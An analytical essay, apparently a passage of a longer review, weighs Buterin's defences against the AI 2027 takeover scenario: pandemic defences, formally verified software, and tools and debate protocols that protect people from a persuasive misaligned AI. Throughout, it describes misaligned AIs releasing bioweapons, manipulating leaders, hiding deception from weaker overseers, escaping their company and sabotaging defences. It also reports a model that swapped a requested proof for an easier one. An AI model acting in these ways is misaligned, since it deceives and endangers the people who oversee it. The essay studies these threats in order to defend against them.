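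Most of this is still only a plan. Snyder-Beattie says human error is one of its greatest weaknesses, because nobody has tested how well the masks fit after eight or ten hours, and he had not worn one for a full working week. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that good masks already existed during COVID and did not stop it. Snyder-Beattie replied that there were too few of them and that people would try much harder against a disease that killed most of its victims. That seems right for a disease with obvious symptoms. In AI 2027, though, the victims feel fine until the final hours, so people would have to take the same precautions based only on a laboratory's warning.

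### When is R0 the wrong measure?

R0 describes how a disease spreads from person to person, not how many people the attacker infects directly. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with *N* people ends after about *N*/(1 − *R*) infections. With Buterin's measures fully in place and an R0 of 15, that is six times the starting number. A release that infects 1,000 people would end with about 6,000 cases. A robot army that could spray 20 million people at once would cause 120 million cases, even with R below 1.

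Consensus-1 also releases a dozen diseases at once. The number doesn't matter for filters and masks, but detection, testing and treatment have to succeed against each disease. If each one independently had a 90 percent chance of being contained, the chance of containing all twelve would be only 28 percent. Containing most of them would still save many people and prevent a clean victory, which is all Buterin claims.

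R0 also leaves out time. A disease with an R of 1.4 that shows no symptoms for years could reach about half the population without people feeling any urgency to wear masks. R0 also doesn't apply to poisons, or to germs that people catch from the environment instead of from each other. For example, it doesn't apply to the chemical spray that triggers the diseases in AI 2027. Clean air and masks might still reduce the dose each person breathes in, but quarantine wouldn't help because nothing spreads from person to person.

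Snyder-Beattie says his plan is not robust to a nuclear war that came first, and that cyberattacks, or drones killing survivors, would make it much harder to carry out. An AI that wanted to kill everyone would have good reason to combine such attacks. Kokotajlo accepts that careful preparation by a friendly rival AI could defeat any one method, including bioweapons, but he expects a more capable attacker to find another method.

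### Mirror life

Buterin sets aside mirror life, which leaves a large gap in his biological argument. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms use right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but immune systems recognize molecules partly by their shape, so they would have great trouble detecting or destroying it.

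It could infect animals and possibly plants as well as people, and persist in soil and dust. Snyder-Beattie fears that tiny amounts would be almost everywhere, so that people would live as if they had no immune system. He does not expect it to replace ordinary bacteria, because it could use less of the available food and would adapt more slowly. He puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10 percent, though probably not above 80 percent.

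R0 is of little use here because people could catch the bacteria from a tree outside the window. Early detection would not help much either, because dying forests and animals would be obvious. Antibiotics might work, but people would have to take them every day for life. Snyder-Beattie estimates that all US antibiotic production, including what farms now use, would cover only about 10 percent of Americans. Masks and filtered buildings would be the main protection, though people might still lose their crops. He thinks a mask that blocks 99 percent of particles has a decent chance of being enough, but people would need something better if the air held more of the bacteria.

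Scientists have responded by trying to prevent anyone from building mirror bacteria. Many who once wanted to make them now lead that effort, and Snyder-Beattie thinks the near-consensus among scientists has cut the danger by a factor of two to four. But this taboo restrains people because they would die along with everyone else, which is not a reason for restraint for an AI that needs no food and cannot fall ill.

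Buterin is probably right that mirror life would work too slowly for a sudden victory. In *The Four Pillars* (2025), Snyder-Beattie notes that plant diseases can take more than a year to cross an orchard, but he suggests that mirror bacteria carried by insects, animals and travelers might spread worldwide within several months. Even that is far slower than a plague that kills most people within hours. Buterin also thinks it is intuitively clearer how to defend against mirror life. That is harder to justify, because nobody has a workable plan for protecting farms and forests, and an AI that does not need them could wait for mirror life to spread.

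## Can software be made too secure for a superintelligence to break?

Air filters, virus sensors and alarms all run on software, so Buterin's medical defenses are useful only if Consensus-1 cannot switch them off remotely. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin says the "endgame" of cybersecurity is "very defense-favoring". Many people, including many security professionals, disagree. They think true cybersecurity is hopeless and that the best anyone can do is fix flaws as they turn up.

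Buterin's argument depends on developers being able to look for flaws before attackers do. If an AI that finds flaws is freely available, a developer can run it on every new version of a program and release the program only when the AI finds nothing more. An attacker who runs the same AI on the released program won't find anything either. Buterin expects some flaws to survive, because people often struggle to define what they want a program to do, and because makers of ordinary consumer software will keep choosing new features over security. He thinks neither problem applies to whether an attacker can take control of "the thing keeping us alive".

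### The end state and the transition

Buterin concedes that in the short term, an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find plenty of flaws. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, similarly expects language models to help defenders more in the long term, although attackers could benefit first if AI companies are careless about releases. It compares language models to fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers helped attackers at first but are now a standard way to protect open-source software.

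The transition was well under way in 2026. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In this case, the company that had the tool early wanted the flaws fixed. Buterin's *A shallow dive into formal verification* (2026) cites Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla concluded from its own work with AI that the number of flaws is finite and that defenders can eventually find them all.

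The end state, however, depends on both sides having equally good tools, and Consensus-1 would presumably have the best bug finder in the world. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and the developer's AI finds 99 percent of them. Ten remain, and a better AI may need only one. Searching for bugs therefore protects the defender only if the attacker isn't much better at it. But a mathematical proof that a program has no flaws of a certain kind holds however clever the attacker is, so Buterin's case that software could withstand a superintelligent hacker relies heavily on such proofs.

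### Are bug rates really falling?

In 2025 Buterin supported his optimism with a trend line of bugs per 1,000 lines of code, for software written with the best security techniques. The figures came from a survey by Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. This is weak evidence because studies count bugs differently, and a line through their results can slope downward even if software hasn't improved.

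Bug counts also include only the bugs that someone has found. The flaws that Mythos Preview discovered were already in the software, but earlier counts didn't include them. For the same reason, the surge in recorded flaws in 2026 doesn't show that software got worse.

Even an accurate bug rate wouldn't show whether a particular system is safe, because the number of flaws also depends on the system's size. At one serious flaw per 10,000 lines, a 10,000-line program has one on average and, if flaws occur independently, about a 37 percent chance of having none. Cutting the rate tenfold raises that chance to about 90 percent, but a system of 10 million lines would still have about 100 serious flaws.

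Buterin's 2026 essay credits progress in software security to better testing, shared libraries that experts have already checked, and programming languages that prevent whole classes of memory errors. These are a better basis for optimism than a trend line because it is clear how each one prevents flaws. He sees proofs written by AI as a way to speed up this progress and doesn't expect them to replace the other methods.

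### What does a proof guarantee?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, and having a computer check the proof. For example, suppose a small program controls the ventilation fan in a public building. Each command it receives contains a requested fan speed *r*, as a percentage of normal full speed. If a command carries the owner's digital signature, the program sets the speed to *r*. Otherwise it sets the speed to *r* or 50, whichever is larger.

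The owner wants to be sure that strangers can't stop the fan, so the specification is:

*After any unsigned command, the fan speed is at least 50 percent.*

The proof takes one line. The larger of two numbers is never smaller than either of them, so the larger of *r* and 50 is at least 50. Ordinary tests would try only some of the possible values of *r*, of which there are about 4.3 billion if the program stores *r* as a 32-bit number. The proof covers all of them, including those no tester would think of, and it holds for any number of unsigned commands in a row.

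Proofs about real programs can run to millions of lines, but nobody has to read them, because proof checkers such as Lean and Rocq verify every step. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that this makes proof writing one of the best uses of language models, since if a model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

People could therefore use a proof from an AI they don't trust, if they trust the checker and understand exactly what the AI has proved. Buterin found out why the second condition matters when a small model he was using, called Leanstral, replaced the statement he had asked it to prove with an easier one.

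### What does a proof leave open?

The fan program has a flaw that the proof doesn't rule out. Someone could send an unsigned command to run the fan at 1,000 percent speed. The larger of 1,000 and 50 is 1,000, so the program would use that speed. This might burn out the motor and stop the fan, which is what the owner wanted to prevent. The proof is still valid, but the specification should also have set an upper limit.

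Similar mistakes have occurred in verified software. Buterin describes a 2011 study that found bugs in CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) with a formal proof of correctness. The proof relied on a mathematical model of the processor that set no limit on the size of a certain number. The real processor had only 16 bits for it, so CompCert could produce instructions that didn't work.

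In other cases the flaw is in code that the proof doesn't cover. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that a library reputed to be verified produced different keys and signatures on different machines when given the same input. The error was in a part that nobody had finished proving correct.

Buterin concludes from such failures that nobody can fully define "secure" in mathematics, because people use the word to mean that a program won't do anything they would object to. He suggests describing the goal in several different ways and proving that the program satisfies all of them. If the building's owner asked ten friends what a fan controller should do, one of them would probably mention a maximum speed, but all ten could overlook the same problem. Buterin admits that ten versions of Ethereum's software could be provably equivalent and share a fatal flaw, though he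 thinks this is much less likely than such a flaw in today's versions.

As proofs become easier to produce, specifications take up more of the work. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how the head of Anthropic's coding tool asked a model to formalize part of the company's software and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that finding them doesn't show that the remaining code is correct. Someone still has to choose the right specification and assumptions.

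A proof about software also assumes that the computer behaves as expected. Chips can leak secrets through side channels, which are physical effects such as small changes in power use. Engineers can try to prove that a chip resists such leaks, but they have to assume what an attacker can measure, and an attacker with better instruments may be able to measure more.

People are another weak point. If someone steals the owner's signing key, or tricks the owner into giving it away, the fan program will correctly obey the thief. A trusted programmer can also sabotage software. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a maintainer of the compression library liblzma had spent years earning other developers' trust and then hidden a backdoor in the library. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues have since used AI agents to prove that parts of liblzma do not misuse memory (*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory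 Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, 2026). Their proofs would not have stopped the backdoor, which the maintainer had hidden in test files and in the scripts that build the library.

### Why small programs and sandboxes help

Most computers run far too much code for anyone to verify all of it soon. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on where to invest in verification, suggests starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines and adding other protections for larger ones.

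One way around this is to reduce the amount of code that has to be trusted. A sandbox restricts a program to the files, memory and devices it needs, so if an attacker takes over the program, the rest of the computer should stay safe. Anthropic found that Claude could sometimes write working attacks on Firefox, but only in a test version without the sandbox and some other protections. The normal sandbox would have contained those attacks, though attackers sometimes find a way out of sandboxes.

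Buterin expects software to split into a "secure core" and a larger, less secure edge. The edge could contain bugs, perhaps more than today's software does, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of careless code. The core would control what the edge can do, and developers would keep it as small as possible. He names operating system kernels, Ethereum and the systems that run connected devices as likely cores.

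In the public building, the fan program would be part of the core. The ventilation scheduling app, the lobby display and the link to the weather forecast would run in sandboxes and send the fan program unsigned requests. If the owner has also added an upper speed limit to the program, an attacker who took over all three could make the air worse by running the fan at 50 percent, but could not turn it off or burn out the motor. The owner would need to verify only the fan program, the sandbox and the small amount of software beneath them.

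This design reduces the number of places where a flaw can be fatal, but makes each remaining flaw more serious. If every city used the same verified core, one mistake in its specification could affect all of them at once, which Buterin's second precondition is meant to exclude. Several independently designed cores would lower this risk, but people would have to write and check more specifications.

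### Can people check the hardware?

A secure core still depends on the chip it runs on. Someone could hide extra circuits in the chip's design or add them at the factory, and a proof about the software wouldn't reveal them. AI can already help check the design. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the AI company Harmonic is verifying hardware designs as well as programs. But even a perfect design doesn't guarantee that the factory followed it.

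Buterin cites IRIS, a project by the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang, as an early attempt to solve this problem. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a suitable camera can photograph the circuits of a finished chip through its back without destroying it. The owner can then compare the picture with the published design. The method requires packaging that leaves the back of the chip visible. The image can reveal large additions or missing blocks, but it is too coarse to show individual transistors in modern chips, so a small change could go unnoticed.

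Buterin therefore wants manufacturers to design critical chips from the start so that people can inspect them. This seems feasible for a fan controller, which can use a simple, slow chip with large features. It would be much harder for the advanced processors in a data center. In AI 2027, AIs direct the building of new factories from 2028 on, so people would need trustworthy chips and inspection equipment before then. Verifiable hardware has much less evidence behind it than verified software.

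### The proofs of 2026

For years, the main objection to formal verification was the amount of labor it required. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years.

The largest project of 2026 was a collaboration between Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total in its title, while Keles puts it at a billion. At seL4's pace of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, people would have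 needed 18,000 person-years to write even the smaller number. That overstates the labor saved, because AI-written proofs tend to be much longer than human ones, but the amount is clearly enormous.

The guarantees are far from showing that all 123 libraries are secure. One typical result covers test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips, which most laptops and phones don't use. It shows that the test programs cannot crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and the input is below a certain size. It doesn't cover functions that the test programs never use, or other kinds of mistake. The result is still valuable because memory errors cause many of the most dangerous flaws.

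Other teams proved stronger properties of single systems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) covers xv6, a complete but very small operating system kernel used in teaching. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues verified part of the software behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents an engine of the kind browsers use to run JavaScript from websites. AI agents wrote both the engine and its proofs.

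| Software | Code and proof | What the proof covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of code, 200,000 of proof | The code does what its specification requires | Start-up code, assembly code and hardware |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of code, 1.6 million of proof | Specific properties of the kernel and programs running on it, down to machine instructions | Mistakes in the models of the processor and memory |
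| Signal's library | 6.5 million lines of proof | Secrecy and authentication, also at the level of machine instructions | Functions beyond one-to-one messaging |
| SafeJIT | Proofs for two types of processor | The engine never runs outdated code or uses memory it shouldn't | Whether the engine computes the right answers |

The xv6 project took 102 days, including the time to build its methods from scratch. That is far less than the 20 person-years spent on seL4, a slightly larger kernel. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of code, compared with 23 for seL4, but the length matters little because a computer checks the proof.

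The Signal project shows how much is left for people to check. Its 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor works. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 260 hours to check those lines, compared with 65,000 hours for the proof. A team could manage that, but could still miss a subtle mistake in that many lines. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the verification covered a small program built around the library's one-to-one messaging functions, not the whole library or the app on people's phones.

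### Could AI break the cryptography?

The fan program trusts any command with a valid signature, so it is only as secure as the signature scheme. No one has proved that schemes like this are unbreakable. Cryptographers prove that anyone who can break the scheme can also solve a particular mathematical problem, then assume that the problem is too hard to solve. Buterin discusses a proof about Signal that has this form. A proof without that assumption would also have to show that P does not equal NP, which is a famous unsolved problem in computer science.

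An AI good enough at mathematics could attack these assumptions by finding a faster way to solve the problem. Even a partial success could matter. If a new method cut a key's security from 128 bits to 64, breaking it would take 2^64 steps instead of 2^128, about 18 billion billion times fewer. A method that still needed 2^100 steps would be a theoretical advance but not a practical threat, because 2^100 steps is far beyond any present computer.

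On 8 October 2026, Buterin warned on X that AI-driven mathematics could weaken cryptography based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Many of the new standards meant to resist quantum computers, including the signature standard ML-DSA, use lattices. *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that Buterin advised developers to rely less on cryptography that might be vulnerable, but told users not to rush to move their money.

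A broken cryptographic scheme would damage Buterin's case more than an ordinary software bug. A developer can usually fix a bug in one program with an update, but if a widely used scheme fails, thousands of programs and devices may need a new one. Anyone who recorded messages encrypted with the old scheme may also be able to read them. Verification doesn't protect against this, because a program can follow its specification perfectly even if the scheme in the specification is broken.

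Defenders have alternatives that depend less on elaborate mathematics. Some signature schemes need only a good hash function, which turns any message into a short, practically unique fingerprint. Buterin has been using AI to verify part of one such scheme. Two people who have met in advance can also encrypt messages with a shared secret key instead of a lattice scheme. These methods are less convenient, because the signatures are large and people have to exchange keys safely, but a city could accept the inconvenience for its ventilation and disease sensors. It would be harder to give up today's methods across the internet, where strangers constantly need to set up secure connections.

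### Which parts of the claim have held up?

Buterin's claim that AI would make strong verification affordable has gained the most support. In 2025 he argued that the superintelligence in AI 2027 should be able to produce code without dangerous flaws. By late 2026, AIs far weaker than that had proved important properties of real software at a small fraction of the old cost, so the case for a small, verified core no longer depends on assuming an extraordinary breakthrough in defense.

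The AI searches of 2026 lend some support to the broader claim that developers will find all the bugs first. But the defenders who succeeded in those searches had early access to the best models, and in AI 2027 the attacker has the best models. The falling trend line adds little support. No one has yet shown that ordinary people or cities could check the advanced chips they depend on.

Cryptography is a serious weak point. Buterin's 2025 essay did not discuss it, but in October 2026 he warned that AI could find weaknesses in it that researchers have not yet discovered. A superintelligence might find many and keep them secret.

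It now seems plausible that people could build a fan controller that even a superintelligence could not hack through a software bug. That would force Consensus-1 to attack the cryptography, the chip, the power supply or the people in charge. Some of those attacks might be easy, but sending drones to thousands of buildings is much slower and more visible than switching off every fan at once.

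## Can a weaker AI protect people from a more persuasive one?

All the other defenses depend on Buterin's third precondition, that Consensus-1 cannot talk people out of defending themselves. For example, a fan controller that nobody can hack won't protect a city that decides not to install it.

### Buterin's two remedies

The first remedy in *My response to AI 2027* is a less uniform information environment. Buterin thinks the internet is already splitting into separate communities as Twitter loses its central place, and he welcomes this despite the chaos. A persuader would then have to win over many audiences instead of one. The split only helps if the audiences don't all depend on the same AI, since newspapers with different owners offer little variety if Agent-5 drafts all their articles.

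His second remedy is an AI that runs on a person's own device, acts in that person's interest and warns of manipulation. His example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone and checks links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. He expects demand for protection against scams to pay for better versions. A person would then face a "Wildly Superintelligent super-persuader" with the help of a "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer".

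Buterin admits that it would be very hard to get everyone to use such tools within the few years AI 2027 allows. As a fallback, he suggests protecting the main decision-makers: politicians, civil servants, and programmers and others at a few companies. That may be enough if everything important happens within one election cycle. In his experience, many of these people already consult several AIs. AI 2027 partly supports him, because OpenBrain would have had to stop using Agent-4 if two members of the joint committee had voted differently. But the members already had evidence against Agent-4 and knew how close DeepCent was, and a manipulation detector would not have changed that.

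An analyzer even slightly weaker than the persuader can protect people only if exposing manipulation is easier than producing it. This may be true because a critic needs to find only one serious flaw, and evidence can disprove a false claim. But the persuader chooses the subject and can mislead people using only true statements. Message Checker's tasks are relatively easy because a link either leads to a fraudulent site or doesn't. It is much harder to tell whether a briefing on Chinese weapons has left out something important.

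### How persuasive is AI already?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations moved people by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

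Model size and personal data affected persuasiveness less than many people had feared. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Special training also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so persuasive AI probably won't be limited to the leading company.

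A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who could choose the issues and prepare in advance. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI. After about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the same AI, they were still 4.1 points behind. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

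The AI's advantage came mostly from the amount of information it supplied. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that software could help protect people by delaying an AI's messages and limiting their length, without needing a brilliant analyzer. But people would still face an AI as persuasive as a champion debater. A superintelligence might also find better arguments instead of more of them, which these experiments could not test.

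Fact-checking may help less than expected. People could hardly tell when the AI was making things up, so they could use help, but accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. In the most persuasive setups of the 2025 experiments, the AI made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, removing the six or seven inaccurate claims would cut a 16-point effect by only about 2 points. A fact-checker could reduce the effect further if people who learned of the errors stopped believing the AI's other claims.

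### Do warnings and AI assistants help?

A short warning can make a chatbot much less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some of them first read a few sentences explaining that developers and users can instruct language models to persuade, and that they may present only one side. The warning cut the change in people's views by 48 percent (margin of error: 37 to 60 percent). Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference.

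The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. But the experiment didn't test whether warned people also resist good advice. If they do, the warning would make them less likely to follow Buterin's honest analyzer as well as the dishonest persuader.

An assistant that points out each manipulative move can do even better, at least when it has information about the manipulator's plan. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful goal, such as steering them toward risky financial decisions. Some of them used an interface called DISARM, which marked the manipulative phrases, named the tactic and explained what the chatbot's goal might be. Their beliefs shifted 78 percent less than those of people without it.

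DISARM got its information from the manipulator. The researchers made the chatbot plan its tactic before each reply and passed the plan to the interface. When they tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately about 100 replies, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance. The experiment therefore shows that people resist manipulation much better once someone has exposed it, but a real analyzer would first have to discover the manipulator's plan, which is the hard part.

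The closest test of Buterin's idea is AI Watchdog, a browser tool that uses a separate open-weight model to watch a conversation and warn the user. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested several versions with 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The chatbot's replies included scripted manipulations, such as flattery or favoring a brand. Without the tool, people followed 71.7 percent of the recommendations the chatbot was steering them toward. The best version, which gave a simple warning at the moment of manipulation, reduced this to 53.7 percent. Asking people to write a response to each warning did not help further.

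The warnings helped, but people still followed more than half of the bad recommendations. Four out of five never reported a manipulative reply, so the warnings seem to have changed what people did without making them better at recognizing manipulation. The chatbot also didn't try to avoid detection, whereas Consensus-1 could test its messages against copies of any publicly available analyzer until they passed.

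### Can a weaker judge tell who is right?

Research on AI debate tests Buterin's assumption more directly. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge, human or AI, decides between them. Safety researchers developed the method to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. In Buterin's version, the persuader and the analyzer are the debaters and the user is the judge.

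Debate can help human judges, though not by a huge amount. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people chose between a true and a false statement on unfamiliar scientific topics. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Talking with a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some cases and the false one in others, did not improve it. A group vote that gave some judges more weight than others did best, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

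A coin toss would get half the answers right, so 57.6 percent accuracy is a weak defense for one person making one decision. The result does support consulting more than one AI, as Buterin says many decision makers do. His first remedy also has some indirect support. Judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a wrong minority when the panel's judges were all alike, but less often when the panel was mixed.

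In these debates, the same model argued for both statements, so the two sides were equally capable. Buterin's analyzer would be weaker than its opponent. Arguing for the truth might make up for that, but this experiment doesn't show how large a gap in ability it could overcome.

Another experiment suggests that users need to check an AI critic's objections themselves. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one AI solve programming and logic problems, a second AI criticize the answer, and a weaker AI judge whether the answer was right. The critic clearly helped in three of the five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the judge did much less checking when there was a critic and just summarized the disagreement.

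A superintelligent analyzer would easily meet the first condition, because it would be much better than its user at finding errors. The second depends on the user. If one AI recommends a treaty and another objects, a minister gains little from knowing that they disagree. The minister has to check the objection, which may be impossible if it concerns secret weapons or advanced biology. In these experiments, a single criticism gave almost all the benefit, so the minister would at least not need to follow a long argument between the two AIs.

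*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often weaker AIs could successfully oversee one that was 400 Elo points more capable in general. Elo ratings are used to compare chess players. A player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), which is 36 percent for a gap of 100 points and 9 percent for a gap of 400. Before making their estimates, the researchers had models play four games that stand in for oversight.

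| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AIs is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from winning trust and escaping from its company | 9.4% |

Debate supports Buterin's assumption better than the other games. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling the judge. The wargame is closer to what happens in AI 2027, but its estimated success rate was less than one in ten. All four rates fell further as the AI under supervision became stronger. The wargame was only role-play, so its exact figure is weak evidence, but the differences between the games suggest that the side exposing the deception has no general advantage.

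### Arguments too long to check

A dishonest AI can also win a debate by making its argument too complicated to check. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe finding this in experiments with human debaters, and they call it the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest side builds a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it. The honest side knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the error.

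Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number that is not prime, so it is a product of smaller whole numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater says it is prime and splits the claim in two: no number below some value *X* divides it, and no number above *X* divides it. At least one half must be false. The honest debater can't tell which without finding a divisor, and this is so hard for large enough numbers that some encryption relies on the difficulty. They consider this example too simple to be a practical problem, but they built less obvious ones for every physics question they were studying.

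Random checks work only if a false argument must contain many errors. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge has time to check 20. If one wrong step is enough to ruin the argument, the judge has a 2 percent chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, the judge has about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes new debate rules based on this difference. One AI breaks its case into smaller claims, and a second AI estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The first AI then has to show that one of the estimates is too high or too low. Even if nobody can find the flaw in a dishonest argument, the second AI can win by giving the argument's claims low probabilities. The paper proves that the second AI, if honest, can win on average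 with about as much computation as its opponent. However, the rules also reject some correct arguments that depend on many delicate steps.

The proof fits Buterin's "slightly less" superintelligent analyzer reasonably well, but it gives no guarantee for an analyzer with a thousandth of the persuader's computing power. The user must also be willing to reject an argument when nobody can point to a mistake in it. That would be hard for a president whose AI adviser warned that China was about to deploy a terrible weapon, because a true warning might also rest on a long and delicate argument.

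In the discussion under Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's essay, Lukas Finnveden said that debate would probably stop working at some level of AI capability. He worried less about obfuscated arguments than about facts that an AI knows and people cannot check. Tom Davidson replied that the evidence of a plot might be simple, such as an AI being caught trying to copy its own weights out of the company. A careful AI would avoid plans that leave such evidence, but Davidson pointed out that this would limit its choices.

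### What about years of advice from a trusted AI?

The persuasion experiments lasted minutes, but in AI 2027 Agent-5 and its successor advise leaders for more than two years. The effect of one conversation mostly fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Frequent conversations could prevent this. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 percent of the effect remained after a month. If every conversation added 12.9 points and 40 percent of the total remained after each month, the shift would level off at about 22 points with monthly conversations and about 68 with weekly ones. The weekly figure is almost certainly too high, because people would run out of doubts to remove and the AI would run out of new arguments. Nobody has measured the effect of a hundred conversations.

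Trust may matter more than repetition. The AIs in these experiments had no track record with the people they talked with. People would trust an AI adviser that had been right about the economy, a medical diagnosis and last month's cyberattack in a way they wouldn't trust a chatbot after 14 minutes. Such an adviser could also be honest nearly all the time and mislead people only when it matters most.

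This would make an analyzer's alarms hard to interpret. Suppose one message in 1,000 is manipulative, and the analyzer catches half of those but also flags 1 percent of honest messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it would correctly flag 50 and wrongly flag 999, so only about one alarm in 21 would be real. People tend to ignore warnings they see often, so most would probably stop reading these long before the important one came.

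Time also gives the defender an advantage, because a persuader that deceives people for years has to avoid exposure every time. If each serious deception independently had a 10 percent chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure in 20 attempts would be 88 percent. One clear exposure could end the leaders' trust in the AI, whereas none of the experiments gave people a reason to stop talking to the chatbot altogether.

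### Whose analyzer would the leaders trust?

Kokotajlo was willing to grant Buterin's argument up to the fallback, but he said decision makers wouldn't get an analyzer nearly as capable as OpenBrain's AI. No other American company in the story has an AI that is both close enough in ability and trustworthy, and nobody in the race ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. DeepCent's AI might be capable enough, but it is misaligned too, because DeepCent raced just as hard. American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese analyzer, and Kokotajlo thinks they would be right not to.

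If the story is right about who has the best AIs, this is a serious problem for the fallback. Protecting a few hundred officials instead of billions of people makes the tools much easier to distribute, but a trustworthy analyzer is just as hard to find. Consulting several AIs doesn't help either if all the capable ones have the same goals.

But leaders don't have to trust an analyzer to learn from it. If DeepCent's AI pointed out that Agent-5's report on a Chinese missile factory contradicted satellite photographs, American officials could look at the photographs themselves. This kind of checking made critics useful in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. It works only for objections that people can verify, and only if DeepCent's AI has a reason to raise them. In the race ending, DeepCent's AI gains more by cooperating with Agent-5, which is willing to share the world with it.

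Some protections don't require an AI nearly as capable as the persuasive one. Officials could read a short warning before each briefing, limit how much an AI may write, and refuse to act on arguments they cannot check. These rules would cost little, and people could adopt them well before 2027. But officials would have to keep following them even after the AI had been right for a year and they believed their rivals in Beijing had stopped taking such precautions.

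## Who would build the defenses if the strongest AIs are misaligned?

Leaders in AI 2027 can't find a trustworthy analyzer because every AI capable enough to serve as one is misaligned. Vaccines, virus sensors and secure software have the same problem, because misaligned AIs invent nearly all new technology in the scenario from 2028 on. This is Kokotajlo's main reason for doubting that Buterin's defenses would exist when people needed them. He agrees that people would have wearable devices that print medicines for their owners if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones. Otherwise, he argues, only OpenBrain's AIs and their descendants could develop the devices, and they would sabotage them wherever that helped their long-term plans.

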